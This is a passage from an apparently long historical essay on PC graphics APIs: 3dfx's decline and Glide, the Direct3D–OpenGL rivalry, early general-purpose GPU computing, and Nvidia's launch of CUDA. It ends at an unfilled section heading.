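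Nvidia released the GeForce 256 in the autumn of 1999. Its circuits for transforming and lighting 3D objects took over part of the geometry work that Voodoo cards left to the PC's main processor. Developers could use these circuits through Direct3D from the start, because Nvidia had worked closely with Microsoft. Glaskowsky had expected 3dfx's next chip, the Voodoo4, before the end of that year, but the Voodoo4 and Voodoo5 did not reach buyers until 2000, when 3dfx was running out of money.

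The two companies were also fighting over patents. 3dfx had sued Nvidia in 1998 over a method for applying several textures at once, and Nvidia responded with its own suit in August 2000. *3dfx Defense* (Hong, 2000) reports that 3dfx saw Nvidia's suit as an attempt to force a settlement. On 15 December 2000, 3dfx agreed to sell its graphics technology to Nvidia for $70 million in cash and, subject to conditions, a million Nvidia shares. Both lawsuits ended as part of the deal, which closed in April 2001.

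The company's last annual report, 3dfx Interactive's *Form 10-K* (2001), gives results for its whole life as a seller of chips and cards:

| Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $6.4 million | 20% | −$14.8 million |
| 1997 | $44.1 million | 49% | −$1.7 million |
| 1998 | $202.6 million | 41% | $21.7 million |
| Year to January 2000 | $360.5 million | 20% | −$63.3 million |
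| Year to January 2001 | $233.1 million | −4% | −$340.5 million |

The increase in revenue after 1998 is misleading because the figures from May 1999 include STB's existing business and whole cards, which sell for more than chips. STB's sales in its 1998 financial year were about $266 million, judging by the share that came from Nvidia-based cards. In its final year, the combined company sold less than STB alone had sold before the merger. The final loss can also mislead, since more than half of it came from writing down the value of past acquisitions and from the accounting treatment of a new one.

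The evidence is rather thin that Glide itself brought 3dfx down because developers abandoned a closed API and the cards that depended on it. Voodoo cards had drivers for Direct3D and OpenGL throughout, and 3dfx's *Voodoo3 Reviewers Guide* (August 1999) advertised more than 500 games that could use them, so developers could drop Glide without losing 3dfx's customers. Maher makes a better case that Glide hurt 3dfx indirectly. In his account, 3dfx put its effort into Glide when it could have worked with Microsoft to get the Voodoo's special features into Direct3D, and its chips still needed Glide to perform at their best when developers had begun to leave it.

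Late hardware better explains 3dfx's failure. The Voodoo arrived after the Vérité but beat it on performance, and Nvidia did much the same to 3dfx with the TNT2 and GeForce 256. 3dfx listed late products and customers' disappointment with existing ones near the top of its reasons for failing, and did not mention Glide among them. This account is hardly impartial, but managers trying to shift blame could easily have named Microsoft instead of their own delays.

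The STB purchase probably made the fall much faster. 3dfx lost its two largest customers and had to keep a factory busy. Part of the drop in gross margin reflects the change from chips to cards, which include expensive parts from other suppliers, but by the final year 3dfx was selling its products for less than they cost to make. In September 2000 its directors decided that it could not continue to make both chips and cards. The merger probably did not cause the fall originally, however. Creative was already selling TNT cards before the deal closed, and card makers had never promised to keep buying from 3dfx. Without the merger they would have sold more Voodoo3 cards in 1999, but they would still have had little reason to wait for a late Voodoo5 while Nvidia offered the GeForce.

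The causes also reinforced each other. 3dfx gave a company with money and engineers a reason to build the most serious Glide wrapper when it cut off Creative. Its delay in releasing its next chip then removed developers' main reason to write special Glide versions. If the hardware had stayed ahead, both the closed API and the card business might have survived longer.

Glide gave 3dfx some protection, but only for months. Studios could port a game to Direct3D within months when they wanted to, and players who switched cards could still play nearly all new releases. They lost access to older Glide-only games, though some owners of Creative's cards could play those too with a free download.

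## Direct3D against OpenGL, 1996 to 2011

As PC games moved from DOS to Windows, developers could choose between two APIs that worked on many companies' graphics cards. OpenGL was an open standard with a long record on expensive workstations. Direct3D was new and belonged to Microsoft, which also owned Windows. Direct3D won the PC games market even though it was not the better API at first.

The workstation maker Silicon Graphics (SGI) developed OpenGL. By 1997 it was governed by the Architecture Review Board, a committee of eight companies that included SGI and Microsoft (Microsoft, 1997). Any company could write its own version if that version passed a set of conformance tests.

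Direct3D grew out of Reality Lab, a library that drew 3D scenes on an ordinary PC and could pass the work to a 3D chip if the PC had one. Microsoft acquired the library in February 1995 when it bought RenderMorphics, a London company. Jacobson (1995), in *INDUSTRY*, forwarded the press release to an internet newsgroup. In it, Microsoft described Reality Lab as a complement to OpenGL, which it thought better suited to professional software.

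Microsoft released Direct3D in June 1996 as part of DirectX, its set of multimedia APIs for Windows. Microsoft (1996) announced that more than 80 companies had committed to Direct3D and that more than 30 titles would use it by the holiday season. It also quoted John Carmack, who called Direct3D "a crucial technology" for the spread of 3D hardware. His company, id Software, was planning a Direct3D version of Quake. According to *Ad Hoc Evangelist* (St. John, 1998), Carmack later told St. John, a former Microsoft employee, that he had recommended Direct3D before programming with either it or OpenGL.

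### Carmack's post of 23 December 1996

By the end of 1996, Carmack had ported Quake to OpenGL, enjoyed it, and then started a Direct3D port that he decided not to finish. He explained why in a public post on 23 December (Carmack, 1996, in *John Carmack Archive*). He compared the APIs on functions, speed, drivers and ease of use, and ease of use mattered most to him.

OpenGL is procedural, which means that a program draws by calling one function after another. Direct3D used execute buffers. The program filled a block of memory with corners and commands and then handed over the whole block. Here is one triangle in each style, with the Direct3D side in outline:

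```
OpenGL
    glBegin(GL_TRIANGLES);
    glVertex3f(0, 0, 0);
    glVertex3f(4, 0, 0);
    glVertex3f(0, 3, 0);
    glEnd();

Direct3D execute buffer
    lock(buffer)
    buffer.corner[0]  = (0, 0, 0)
    buffer.corner[1]  = (4, 0, 0)
    buffer.corner[2]  = (0, 3, 0)
    buffer.command[0] = draw a triangle from corners 0, 1 and 2
    unlock(buffer)
    run(buffer)
```

The real Direct3D code was much longer. Carmack complained that jobs needing a single line in OpenGL often took half a page. Execute buffers were meant to collect a lot of work and submit it with a single call, so nobody would have used one for a single triangle. But the best batch size varied from card to card, and Microsoft left programmers to find it even though a driver could have done so. Carmack thought the only practical solution was to write a procedural layer on top of the buffers, whereas OpenGL was already procedural.

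He expected well-written drivers for the two APIs to differ in speed by less than 10% for at least several years. Both had the functions that games needed, and he named a few Direct3D features he would have liked in OpenGL. He admitted that consumer cards had more Direct3D drivers than OpenGL drivers, though Direct3D had no conformance tests and its drivers behaved inconsistently. He hoped that his OpenGL version of Quake would persuade card makers to write more OpenGL drivers.

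Carmack wanted a common API only because there were so many kinds of graphics card. He wrote that if one compatible line of hardware did what id wanted and "covered 90+ percent of the target market", he would not want a 3D API for the games he sold. He would be "writing straight to the metal", as he always had for games that ran without a 3D chip. He would still want an API for research and for making tools, but it would not need to be widely used.

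This condition is a fair guide to when developers will accept a vendor API. With a common API, developers give up some control over the chip but can sell to customers who own other chips. In the earlier example of a game with 100,000 likely sales at a margin of $20, the last 10% of buyers are worth $200,000. That barely covers a $150,000 port, so Carmack's threshold is roughly where supporting other chips stops being clearly worthwhile. Even ATI, the market leader, was far below that threshold in 1998.

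### Microsoft's answer and the case for OpenGL

Alex St. John, who promoted DirectX to developers for Microsoft, wrote a reply that his colleague posted to a newsgroup in February 1997 as *Alex St John on D3D,OGL, and John Carmack* (Taylor, 1997). St. John conceded that Direct3D was too hard to learn and that Microsoft had documented it badly. He promised simpler drawing calls, which Microsoft delivered that summer as DrawPrimitive.

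He defended Direct3D mainly as a driver model, a set of operations that every chip maker's driver must supply. He wrote that every major 3D card on sale had a Direct3D driver, which OpenGL could not match. He also doubted that consumer chips would develop along the lines of SGI's workstations. Microsoft had to choose a driver model before anyone knew what the next chips would look like. A model that suited this year's chips might be obsolete by the following Christmas, while one that suited next year's would run this year's games slowly, and developers would ignore it. A model designed for both would arrive months late and confuse everybody.

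Brian Hook, a graphics consultant who later joined id, answered that OpenGL had avoided this problem by keeping the API separate from the driver model, so a company could completely redesign its drivers without breaking any programs. He also thought OpenGL would have had just as many drivers if Microsoft had promoted it to chip makers as hard as it promoted Direct3D. Samuel Paik, another programmer in the discussion, offered a better explanation of why Microsoft cared so much about driver models. Most workstation makers controlled both the hardware and the operating system, while Microsoft controlled only the operating system and needed other companies to write its drivers. Paik also admitted that OpenGL was large, which made it slow to tune, and that it was a poor fit for some unusual consumer chips.

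Chris Hecker made the fullest technical case for OpenGL in *An Open Letter to Microsoft*, which Game Developer magazine published in spring 1997. He had worked at Microsoft and argued against OpenGL there before changing his mind. One of his examples was an object that never changes shape, such as the body of an aeroplane. An OpenGL program can put the object in a display list, which the program cannot edit afterwards, so the driver can convert the list to whatever format suits the chip and store it on the card. A driver could not safely do the same with a Direct3D execute buffer, because the buffer had a fixed format and the program could change it at any time.

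Execute buffers caused extra copying for objects that change in every frame. The game wrote each object's corners to main memory, then Direct3D read them, rearranged them and wrote them out again for the card. OpenGL could send them to the card almost directly. Hecker admitted that his argument was weakest for objects with only a few moving corners, because editing a buffer might be efficient in that case.

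He also preferred OpenGL's extension system. A chip maker with a new feature could publish its own extension immediately, other companies could adopt it, and the committee could eventually add it to the standard. With Direct3D, the chip maker had to persuade Microsoft to add the feature. Some people at Microsoft told Hecker that they could add features faster than a committee, but he thought the opposite was true.

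### Who would write the drivers

To support OpenGL on Windows, a chip maker could either write the entire API itself, which was a big job, or write a much smaller "mini client driver" that handled rasterization and leave the rest to Microsoft's code. The smaller driver required a kit that Microsoft had not released for Windows 95.

In June 1997, 56 game developers signed an open letter asking Microsoft for the OpenGL driver kit. They wanted Direct3D and OpenGL to compete on technical merit, and in PR Newswire's *Top Game Developers Call on Microsoft to Actively Support OpenGL* (1997) they argued that Microsoft had to help because of its "control over the operating system". Carmack warned that without the kit there would be several inconsistent partial drivers. 3dfx's MiniGL was already one such driver. According to *Microsoft and 3D Graphics*, a paper hostile to the company, Microsoft had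 given the kit to chip makers and then withdrawn it, which forced some of them to recall drivers they were testing.

SGI could not easily fill the gap. The OpenGL ARB's *ARB Meeting Notes* (1996) record that when the committee discussed SGI's own software in December 1996, Microsoft's delegate objected to anyone replacing Microsoft's version of OpenGL and said the company would not support computers on which somebody had. Hecker added that Microsoft did not allow its own OpenGL team to promote the API to game developers. Engineers at several leading chip makers told him they agreed with his article but were afraid to say so publicly. These are mostly complaints from one side, but they are consistent with each other, and the missing kit is documented.

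Microsoft denied that it meant to abandon OpenGL. At a developer conference in July, Microsoft (1997) promised to keep supporting it and showed Carmack's GLQuake, an OpenGL program, running on Direct3D drivers. Thurrott (1997), in *Direct3D vs. OpenGL continues*, reports that a summer intern had written the translation layer in three weeks, covering the 50 of OpenGL's 360 calls that the game used. The translated game ran one frame per second slower than the original on a 3dfx card and, by Microsoft's account, one frame per second faster on Nvidia's new Riva 128.

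The publicity annoyed Carmack, since the argument had never been about speed. He later accepted that translation worked for games of that generation, whose speed depended mostly on how fast the card could fill in pixels, but he expected it to fail once games drew millions of triangles a second. The demonstration supports his prediction of a small speed difference. It also suggests that converting a game's drawing code took little work, at least when the game used so few calls. The shortage of OpenGL drivers was probably a bigger obstacle than conversion.

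Microsoft had fired St. John a few weeks earlier over emails he sent to senior executives. He now wrote that Carmack was right about OpenGL in theory but that it would never happen in practice because of "cold market forces, politics, and NDA's".

### Fahrenheit

In December 1997 the two sides appeared to make peace. SGI and Microsoft announced a joint kit for writing OpenGL drivers, and nine days later Microsoft (1997) and SGI announced Fahrenheit, a project to develop a successor to both APIs. It had three parts:

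- A low-level API would replace Direct3D and OpenGL for games and professional software. It was due in the first half of 2000, on Windows only.
- A scene graph would let programmers describe the objects in a scene and leave more of the drawing to the library. It was due a year earlier, on Windows and on SGI's operating system, IRIX.
- A set of extensions, due at the same time as the scene graph, would handle very large models, such as a whole car.

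The terms favoured Microsoft. The low-level API would run existing Direct3D programs and use existing Direct3D drivers, but the companies promised only "functional compatibility" with OpenGL. SGI presumably accepted this because it wanted to sell computers that ran Windows. Its traditional business was in trouble because the scale of the games market let ATI and Nvidia sell professional cards at prices SGI could not match.

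The Fahrenheit project collapsed in late 1999. People at SGI and its partner Hewlett-Packard told Jones, a reporter for Tech Monitor, that the main cause was Linux. Linux had hardly mattered commercially in 1997, but by 1999 it was a cheap potential rival to Windows NT, and Microsoft did not want Fahrenheit to run on it. Without Linux, the partners saw little point in a cross-platform API. They had also argued with Microsoft over features, because Microsoft cared about games and they cared about workstations, and the code had grown enormous as everyone added to it.

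In *What you get for trusting Ms*, Byars (1999) forwarded an article from The Register that quoted an email by Taylor. Taylor wrote that OpenGL was "not strategic for us" and that only 5% to 10% of programs outside the Quake family used it. He said Microsoft still had too few Direct3D drivers. He regretted that the company had not given chip makers its OpenGL translation layer two years earlier, because they could then have concentrated on Direct3D drivers.

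Microsoft left OpenGL out of the drivers it supplied with Windows 2000, and Architosh (1999) reported that chip makers would have to provide their own OpenGL drivers. They had good reason to, because Quake and professional design software needed OpenGL. OpenGL therefore survived on Windows, even though SGI had spent two years helping to design a replacement for the API, which was its own.

### How Direct3D pulled ahead

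Microsoft made Direct3D easy to get. It charged nothing for the files players' computers needed, so studios could include them with their games. People also downloaded the files more than 15 million times between August 1998 and March 1999, according to Microsoft's *Developers Support Windows as Gaming Platform* (1999).

DirectX also included APIs for 2D graphics, sound, joysticks and online play (Microsoft 1997), while OpenGL dealt only with graphics. Microsoft (1997) reported that DirectX games made up more than half of sales among the 30 leading PC games of the 1996 holiday season. That figure is weak evidence of how widely Direct3D was used, because a game counted even if it used DirectX only for sound, but it shows that most successful studios were already working with Microsoft's package.

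Microsoft improved DirectX every year. In July 1999, Glaskowsky (1999) reported that almost all PC multimedia developers preferred it and that OpenGL and Glide were falling further behind with each version. DirectX 7, then in testing, already supported transform and lighting circuits like those in the upcoming GeForce 256. Most games still did that work with their own code. To use the new circuits through Direct3D, games also had to use its geometry functions, so studios had a reason to move more of their code to Microsoft's API as hardware improved.

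DirectX 8 followed at the end of 2000, which is when DirectX became the industry standard, according to Dow's *Evolving graphics APIs*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenGL 3 & DirectX 11* and TechRadar's *The death of DirectX* both call it the first version to overtake OpenGL in features. It introduced programmable shaders, small programs that run for every vertex or pixel, which later gave programmers a way to do general computing on GPUs.

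With shaders, Microsoft was in effect setting minimum requirements for other companies' chips. Blythe (2006), in *The Direct3D 10 System*, a paper by one of Microsoft's designers, gives the number of instructions that each version of the specification allowed:

| Shader specification | Year | Program for each corner | Program for each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2001 | 128 | 12 |
| 2.0 | 2002 | 256 | 96 |
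| 3.0 | 2004 | at least 512 | at least 512 |
| 4.0 | 2006 | at least 64K | at least 64K |

Microsoft published version 3.0 in 2002, two years before any chip supported it. Version 4.0 was part of Direct3D 10, which Microsoft spent three years designing with game developers and chip makers while several companies worked on matching chips. Blythe told Neowin in *The People Behind DirectX 10* that his job was to find out what problems developers had and what was practical in hardware, then "hammer out" a design that covered as much as possible.

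One problem developers reported was the variety of cards, which led them to write separate code for a few families of chip and a basic version for all the others. Direct3D had allowed this variety through capability bits, which are yes-or-no flags that a game reads to find out what a card can do. Hecker had criticised them in 1997 because they could not describe, for example, a chip that supported either of two features but not both together. In Direct3D 10, Microsoft removed the flags and required every compatible chip to support a fixed set of features. A chip maker that ignored this requirement could not have advertised its card for the newest games, so Microsoft had great influence over other companies' products.

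OpenGL's committee found this sort of decision harder because its members competed with each other and each promoted its own features. Tom's Hardware contrasts this with Microsoft, which consulted ATI and Nvidia and decided for them when they disagreed. As Hecker had argued, extensions were the quickest way for a chip maker to get a feature to its own customers. But until other companies adopted an extension, it worked on only one brand of chip, and a studio that used it had to write special versions again. Microsoft got the same feature onto every company's cards sooner, which mattered more to most studios. By Dow's estimate, OpenGL was generally about a year behind.

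Microsoft's control of Direct3D 9 left chip makers with no official way to add features. Real-Time Rendering's *DX9 GPU Hacks* describes the undocumented tricks they used to add them anyway.

The Xbox, Microsoft's first games console, gave Direct3D a second large market from 2001 and supported only DirectX. OpenGL had always run on more operating systems, but Hecker observed in *Me and OpenGL* that Direct3D now covered two platforms on which a studio could sell a lot of games. More than twenty years after the first Xbox, Microsoft's *OpenGL® on DX12 enables STEEL ASSAULT to launch on Xbox* described how a small studio had used a translation layer to bring an OpenGL game to the current model.

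In March 2011 Carmack told Hardwidge (2011), in *Carmack*, that Direct3D had become "a rather better API". He credited Microsoft with breaking compatibility with old programs, which OpenGL's committee had been reluctant to do. Direct3D also worked better with programs that used several processor cores. But id was still using OpenGL, which Carmack attributed to "inertia". The company could have converted its games fairly quickly, but its design tools shared code and data with them, and he did not want to rework all of that for a doubtful gain. This ordinary, sensible switching cost kept the best-known OpenGL studio on an API that its lead programmer thought was worse.

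### Quality or control of Windows

The dates are evidence against the view that Direct3D won because it was better. In 1997 even its chief promoter admitted that it was hard to use. Most developers had chosen it by 1999, judging by Taylor's estimate and Glaskowsky's report, but it did not overtake OpenGL in features until the end of 2000. TechRadar, however, says OpenGL led until the end of the decade because of id's games. That may be true of the most admired games, but it is hard to reconcile with the number of titles that used each interface.

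An interface's quality can also include its driver support. In 1997, a studio that wanted its game to run on as many cards as possible was right to pick Direct3D, because it had more drivers than OpenGL. That was partly because Microsoft promoted Direct3D to chip makers while holding back the kit that would have made OpenGL drivers easy to write.

Sega's Dreamcast console offers a rough comparison. Microsoft supplied a version of DirectX for it, but Sega's own development system arrived earlier, ran faster and made better use of the console's graphics chip. Glaskowsky estimated Microsoft's share of Dreamcast titles at about 20%. Direct3D had also arrived late and with worse tools on Windows, but it won there. The obvious difference is that Microsoft controlled Windows, while Sega controlled the Dreamcast. Another is that every Dreamcast had the same chip, which fully met Carmack's 90% condition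 and left developers little use for Direct3D's common driver model.

Microsoft's control of Windows did not bring every developer to Direct3D. In December 1999 Microsoft itself described OpenGL as the preferred API for many professional graphics programs, which also ran on Windows. The makers of those programs had years of OpenGL code, while most game studios were writing for 3D hardware for the first time. Microsoft's influence over drivers and distribution seems to have mattered most to developers who had no existing code to rewrite.

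According to Dow, Microsoft made no major improvements to DirectX 11 for about four years after 2009, and OpenGL overtook it in features during that time. By then hardly any games used OpenGL except a few on Apple's computers, and the new features did not bring studios back. Microsoft's control of Windows probably gave Direct3D its lead, and ten years of good engineering made that lead much harder to reverse.

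Hecker thinks the contest was a waste. In his view, cheap chips and the engineers who left SGI to design them would have driven progress with either API. If Microsoft had adopted OpenGL and adapted it to consumer cards, developers would have started with a proven design and avoided about five poor versions of Direct3D. He may well be right about the 1990s. It is less clear that OpenGL would have improved as fast as Direct3D did in the following decade, because Microsoft would have needed to persuade the committee to accept changes or make them without its approval. Direct3D's history also fits Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that ownership can correct a bad standard, since Microsoft paid to improve Direct3D because it expected to profit from a better version.

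### Lock-in to Windows, competition in chips

Direct3D tied players to Windows without tying them to a brand of graphics card. A player could replace an Nvidia card with an ATI card and keep playing the same Direct3D games, but one who moved to a Macintosh or to Linux would lose every game that had not been ported. Microsoft said in 1996 that it would bring Direct3D to Apple's computers, but by 1999 it was refusing to offer DirectX on any rival operating system because it regarded the API as a competitive advantage for Windows.

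Microsoft did not sell graphics chips, so it benefited when several companies competed to make them faster and cheaper. A common driver model therefore suited it. 3dfx made its money selling chips, so it had the opposite interest with Glide.

The arrangement also suited Nvidia while it was small. According to Dow, Nvidia was the first graphics chip company to embrace DirectX, and in 1996 it declared that it would not have its own API. Katz and Shapiro's model predicts this choice for a company with few users. Carmack thought Nvidia's first chip was so bad that it could have poisoned the industry, but by the time of his interview with St. John he considered the Riva 128 probably the best chip available. Nvidia could recover that quickly because buyers of its new chip did not have to wait for developers to write games for it.

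The same rule also left Nvidia exposed, since any rival with a better chip and a good Direct3D driver could take its customers. But few companies could afford to try, and by the time Hecker looked back on the contest, only Nvidia, ATI and Intel were left in the PC graphics market. A common API let them compete to run the same games, but each still had to pay for a new chip design and drivers every generation.

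## From graphics tricks to CUDA, 2001 to 2009

Microsoft added programmable shaders to Direct3D to give games better lighting and more varied surfaces. Researchers soon noticed that a shader could add and multiply any numbers, whether or not they stood for colours. At first the results were too crude for most science, because the chips stored each part of a colour in 8 bits, which allows only 256 values. In 2002 ATI's Radeon 9700 began to calculate pixels in floating point, the format scientists use for fractions and very large or small numbers.

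*A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2007) compared the gaming cards of 2006 with a fast dual-core Intel processor. ATI's Radeon X1900 XTX reached 240 gigaflops, or 240 billion floating-point operations a second, while the Intel chip had a theoretical peak of 25.6. An Nvidia card priced similarly to the Radeon, at $378, could move data to and from memory six times as fast as the Intel chip. Central processors use much of their circuitry to run a single sequence of instructions quickly. Graphics chips can use more of theirs for arithmetic because they apply the same operations to huge numbers of pixels.

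Neither OpenGL nor Direct3D had a command for plain calculation, however, so researchers had to present every problem to the card as a picture.

### Calculating by drawing

Suppose a researcher wanted to add two lists of a million numbers. Göddeke, in *GPGPU::Basic Math Tutorial*, taught newcomers a method that would work like this:

1. Pack each list into a texture, the kind of image that a game paints on a wall. A million numbers fit into an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with a number in place of each colour.
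2. Create a third, empty texture and tell OpenGL to draw into it instead of onto the screen. The answer needs its own texture because the chip cannot read and write the same one while drawing.
3. Write a pixel shader that looks up one pixel in each input image, adds the two values and returns the sum as a colour.
4. Line up the view so that each pixel matches one number, and draw a rectangle over the whole image. The chip then runs the shader a million times.
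5. Copy the finished image back to main memory and read its colours as numbers.

The program had to open a window to get access to the card. It also had to be written for particular cards, because OpenGL offered floating-point textures only through extensions, and ATI's cards and different generations of Nvidia's supported different combinations of them. Göddeke concluded that no single program would work on all the cards in his tutorial. OpenGL let games run on every company's chips, but researchers who used it for arithmetic again had to write separate versions.

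Some calculations hardly fitted the method, because a pixel shader could read from any position in a texture but write only to its own pixel. If a million numbers each have to move to a new position, an ordinary processor can read each number and write it to that position. A shader instead had to find, for each output pixel, the number that belonged there. Owens and colleagues list ways round this, such as attaching a destination to each number and sorting the list, but all of them meant extra work.

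The chips also lacked whole-number arithmetic, which ruled out most cryptography, and the 64-bit precision that many large scientific simulations need. Few debugging tools existed, so programmers often checked a calculation by displaying its intermediate values as coloured dots. Owens and colleagues wrote that a project often needed experts in both computer graphics and the scientific problem. The method still suited many problems. NVIDIA's *GPU Gems 2* mentions image processing, matrix algebra and grid-based physical simulations, all of which arrange their data much like a picture.

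### Brook and Close to Metal

At Stanford University, a group that included Ian Buck and Pat Hanrahan wrote software that hid the graphics operations from programmers. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) describes this system, which extended the C programming language with streams, collections of data that the chip can process in parallel, and kernels, functions that run on every item in a stream. To add two lists, a programmer wrote a kernel containing the line `result = a + b` and called it once, and Brook created the textures, the shader and the rectangle.

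The group tested Brook on five tasks, including ray tracing and the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Brook's programs ran about as fast as handwritten GPU code and up to seven times as fast as the same task on a processor. But Michalakes (2007), in *Review of Stream Computing on Graphics Hardware*, noted that no GPU version of the Fourier transform in Buck's dissertation beat the processor. Buck had used a demanding baseline, a program that tries many versions of the transform and keeps the fastest.

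Multiplying large matrices, which later became the main work of AI chips, also went less well than the hardware promised. Hanrahan (2004), in *Stream Programming Environments*, gave these results:

| Chip | Speed on matrix multiplication | Share of the chip's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Pentium 4 | 7.8 gigaflops | 65% |
| Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra | 9.3 gigaflops | 17% |
| ATI Radeon X800 XT (pre-release) | 11.4 gigaflops | 18% |

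The graphics chips spent most of their time waiting for data. Hanrahan called this a problem with the architecture, which no programming language could fix.

People downloaded Brook more than 6,300 times in the eight months after its release in December 2003. ATI and Nvidia both helped fund Stanford's work on Brook. It ran on both companies' cards, so neither could expect it to win customers from the other.

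AMD bought ATI in October 2006, and in November AMD (2006) announced Close to Metal, a vendor API that bypassed graphics and gave programs direct access to the chip's instructions and memory. AMD claimed up to eight times the performance of the graphics APIs. In later slides, Hanrahan reported a test that multiplied one list of numbers by a constant and added the result to another. ATI's X1900 reached 6 gigaflops through both Direct3D and Close to Metal. The test does very little arithmetic for each number it fetches, so memory speed probably set the limit, and other programs may have gained more.

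AMD wrote the *ATI CTM Guide* (2006), the manual for its Close to Metal interface, for "experienced design engineers" and expected other people to build friendlier languages on top. It launched a special card for the interface, priced at around $2,600 according to The Register's *AMD ships Stream chip and coding kit* (2006), although Close to Metal also worked on at least some gaming cards. By September 2007 AMD was already reworking the interface. *Hardware and Compute Abstraction Layers for Accelerated Computing Using Graphics Hardware* (Doggett and Hensley, 2007) presented a new kit with two layers, one for a particular chip and another meant to stay the same across chips. AMD later promoted Brook+, its version of Stanford's Brook language, as the usual way to program its cards.

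### How a CUDA program runs

NVIDIA (2006) announced CUDA on 8 November 2006, six days before AMD's announcement and ten years after Nvidia had said it would not have its own API. Buck, who had by then moved to Nvidia, worked on it. CUDA first ran on the new GeForce 8800 cards, which cost $599 and $449. Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006) reported that Nvidia was aiming the cards at "hardcore gamers". At first, only registered developers could get the programming kit. NVIDIA (2007) released a public test version, with a C compiler, on 16 February 2007.

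In CUDA, a programmer writes a kernel in C with a few additions and says how many threads should run it. CUDA organises the threads into blocks of equal size, and all the blocks together make up a grid. This is the whole GPU part of a program that adds two lists of a million numbers:

```
__global__ void add(float *a, float *b, float *c, int n)
{
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
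    if (i < n)
        c[i] = a[i] + b[i];
}

add<<<3907, 256>>>(a, b, c, 1000000);
```

The last line launches 3,907 blocks of 256 threads, because 3,906 blocks would leave 64 of the 1,000,000 pairs without a thread. Each thread finds its pair by multiplying its block's number by 256 and adding its place within the block. CUDA counts from zero, so thread 5 of block 2 adds the pair at position 2 × 256 + 5 = 517. The grid has 1,000,192 threads in all, and the test `i < n` stops the last 192 from reading and writing beyond the end of the lists.

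With CUDA, the programmer no longer needs textures, rectangles or colours. A thread can also write to any position in a list, so moving a million numbers to new positions takes one line, `c[position[i]] = a[i]`. Copying the lists to the card is still slow, as it was when Göddeke was writing, and a program that only adds two lists may spend more time copying them than it saves by adding them on the card. CUDA helps when the card does a lot of work on data that is already there.

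Threads in the same block can cooperate because they have a small, fast shared memory on the chip and can wait for each other at an agreed point in the program. Digital Engineering's *NVIDIA Unveils CUDA* used this memory's early name, the Parallel Data Cache.

Shared memory dealt with the bottleneck that Hanrahan had found in matrix multiplication. Each number in the answer depends on a row of one matrix and a column of the other. Multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices with one thread per answer takes about a million threads. If each thread fetches its own row and column, together they read about 2.1 billion numbers from the card's main memory. If the threads work in blocks of 16 by 16, each block can load small squares of both matrices into shared memory, one pair at a time. Sixteen threads then use each number loaded, which reduces the total to about 134 million.

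Threads in different blocks cannot normally wait for each other, so the chip can run the blocks in any order. A GeForce 8800 had 128 cores and could work on many blocks at once, while a cheaper card with fewer cores worked through the same 3,907 blocks more slowly. The programmer didn't have to know which card the user owned.

### PTX and old programs on new chips

A CUDA program containing only the instructions of a 2007 chip could fail on a 2010 chip. PTX, which NVIDIA listed among the new features of CUDA 1.0, solves this with an intermediate code for an imaginary chip:

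1. The developer's compiler turns the kernel into PTX and usually also into finished instructions for one or more existing chips. Both go into the program that users receive.
2. When the program starts, the driver looks for finished instructions that match the user's chip.
3. If it finds none, because the chip is newer than the program, it translates the PTX into that chip's instructions and runs the result.

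Nvidia therefore has to write one new translator for each generation of chips, and its customers can keep their programs, as players could already keep their Direct3D games. Close to Metal started without a translation layer, which helps explain why AMD reworked it so soon.

PTX can help a program run on later chips only if the developer includes it, and PTX that uses a new feature will not run on older chips. Some programmers assumed that groups of 32 threads would run in step and did not tell them to wait for each other. Their programs could fail on later chips, which did not always keep the threads in step. Otherwise, an old kernel should still give correct answers.

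A program written for an older chip may not run as fast on a new one as the hardware allows. The driver can choose better instructions, but it does not redesign the program. The GeForce 8800 gave each group of cores 16 kilobytes of shared memory, and chips from 2010 offered up to 48. In matrix multiplication, using the extra memory to hold larger squares of each matrix would reduce reads from main memory, but a kernel written for squares of 16 by 16 keeps using them until somebody rewrites it. Nvidia took on much of this work for common operations by supplying mathematics libraries with CUDA and retuning them for new chips. Programs that called the libraries could get faster without being rewritten, while developers with their own kernels had to choose between running old code at a moderate speed and tuning it again.

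PTX also let the installed base accumulate over time. A CUDA program written in 2007 could run on every suitable card Nvidia had already sold and on those it would sell next. ATI cards could not run it because ATI's driver did not accept PTX.

### Users before demand

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, explained the strategy many years later in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. He believed that developers choose a platform because many people already have it, and that an elegant design matters much less. Nvidia was selling millions of GeForce cards a year, so it put CUDA into all the new ones "whether customers use it or not". This built an installed base for CUDA among people who had never heard of it, whereas Glide's had stayed small because 3dfx depended on people choosing an expensive card for games.

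CUDA 1.0 added support for the GeForce 8600 and 8500, which were cheaper than the 8800. At first, users needed a separate driver for computing. Starting with version 1.1, described in Nvidia's *Download The CUDA Production Release*, the ordinary display driver included CUDA, so a gamer who updated the driver to play a new game could also run CUDA programs. Nvidia charged nothing for the compiler, libraries or driver.

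Huang's argument fits companies that sell software better than it fits CUDA's first users. A scientist who writes a simulation for one laboratory doesn't need millions of other people to own the right card. It mattered more that a single card cost $449 or less, and that a laboratory might already have one because somebody there played games. Huang recalled that researchers discovered CUDA on the GeForce cards in PCs they had built themselves. The large installed base helped them later, when they wanted to share code, hire somebody who knew CUDA or sell a program.

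Nvidia also spent money on teaching. Its staff wrote books and taught classes, and it named some universities CUDA Centers of Excellence, including Illinois, Utah and National Taiwan University by early 2009. Nvidia's *2009 Press Releases* (2009) also lists the University of Tennessee, which put CUDA into its curriculum and was developing linear algebra libraries. In its annual report for the year to January 2010, Nvidia counted 60,000 active developers, without explaining what made a developer active, and more than 300 universities in 39 countries that taught CUDA. That was a large number of universities for a three-year-old product, and their graduates played roughly the same role for CUDA that trained typists had played for QWERTY.

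Demand from industry was harder to see. When NVIDIA released the test version, it suggested uses in biology, financial modelling, and seismic surveys for oil and gas. The annual report mentions a Japanese scientist who studied tsunamis and a physicist in Taiwan who expected CUDA to let him finish his life's work within his lifetime. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had also endorsed CUDA. NVIDIA picked these examples to impress shareholders, but they come mostly from research. It had also hired the Indian company Wipro to help businesses move large amounts of existing software to GPUs.

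### What it cost Nvidia

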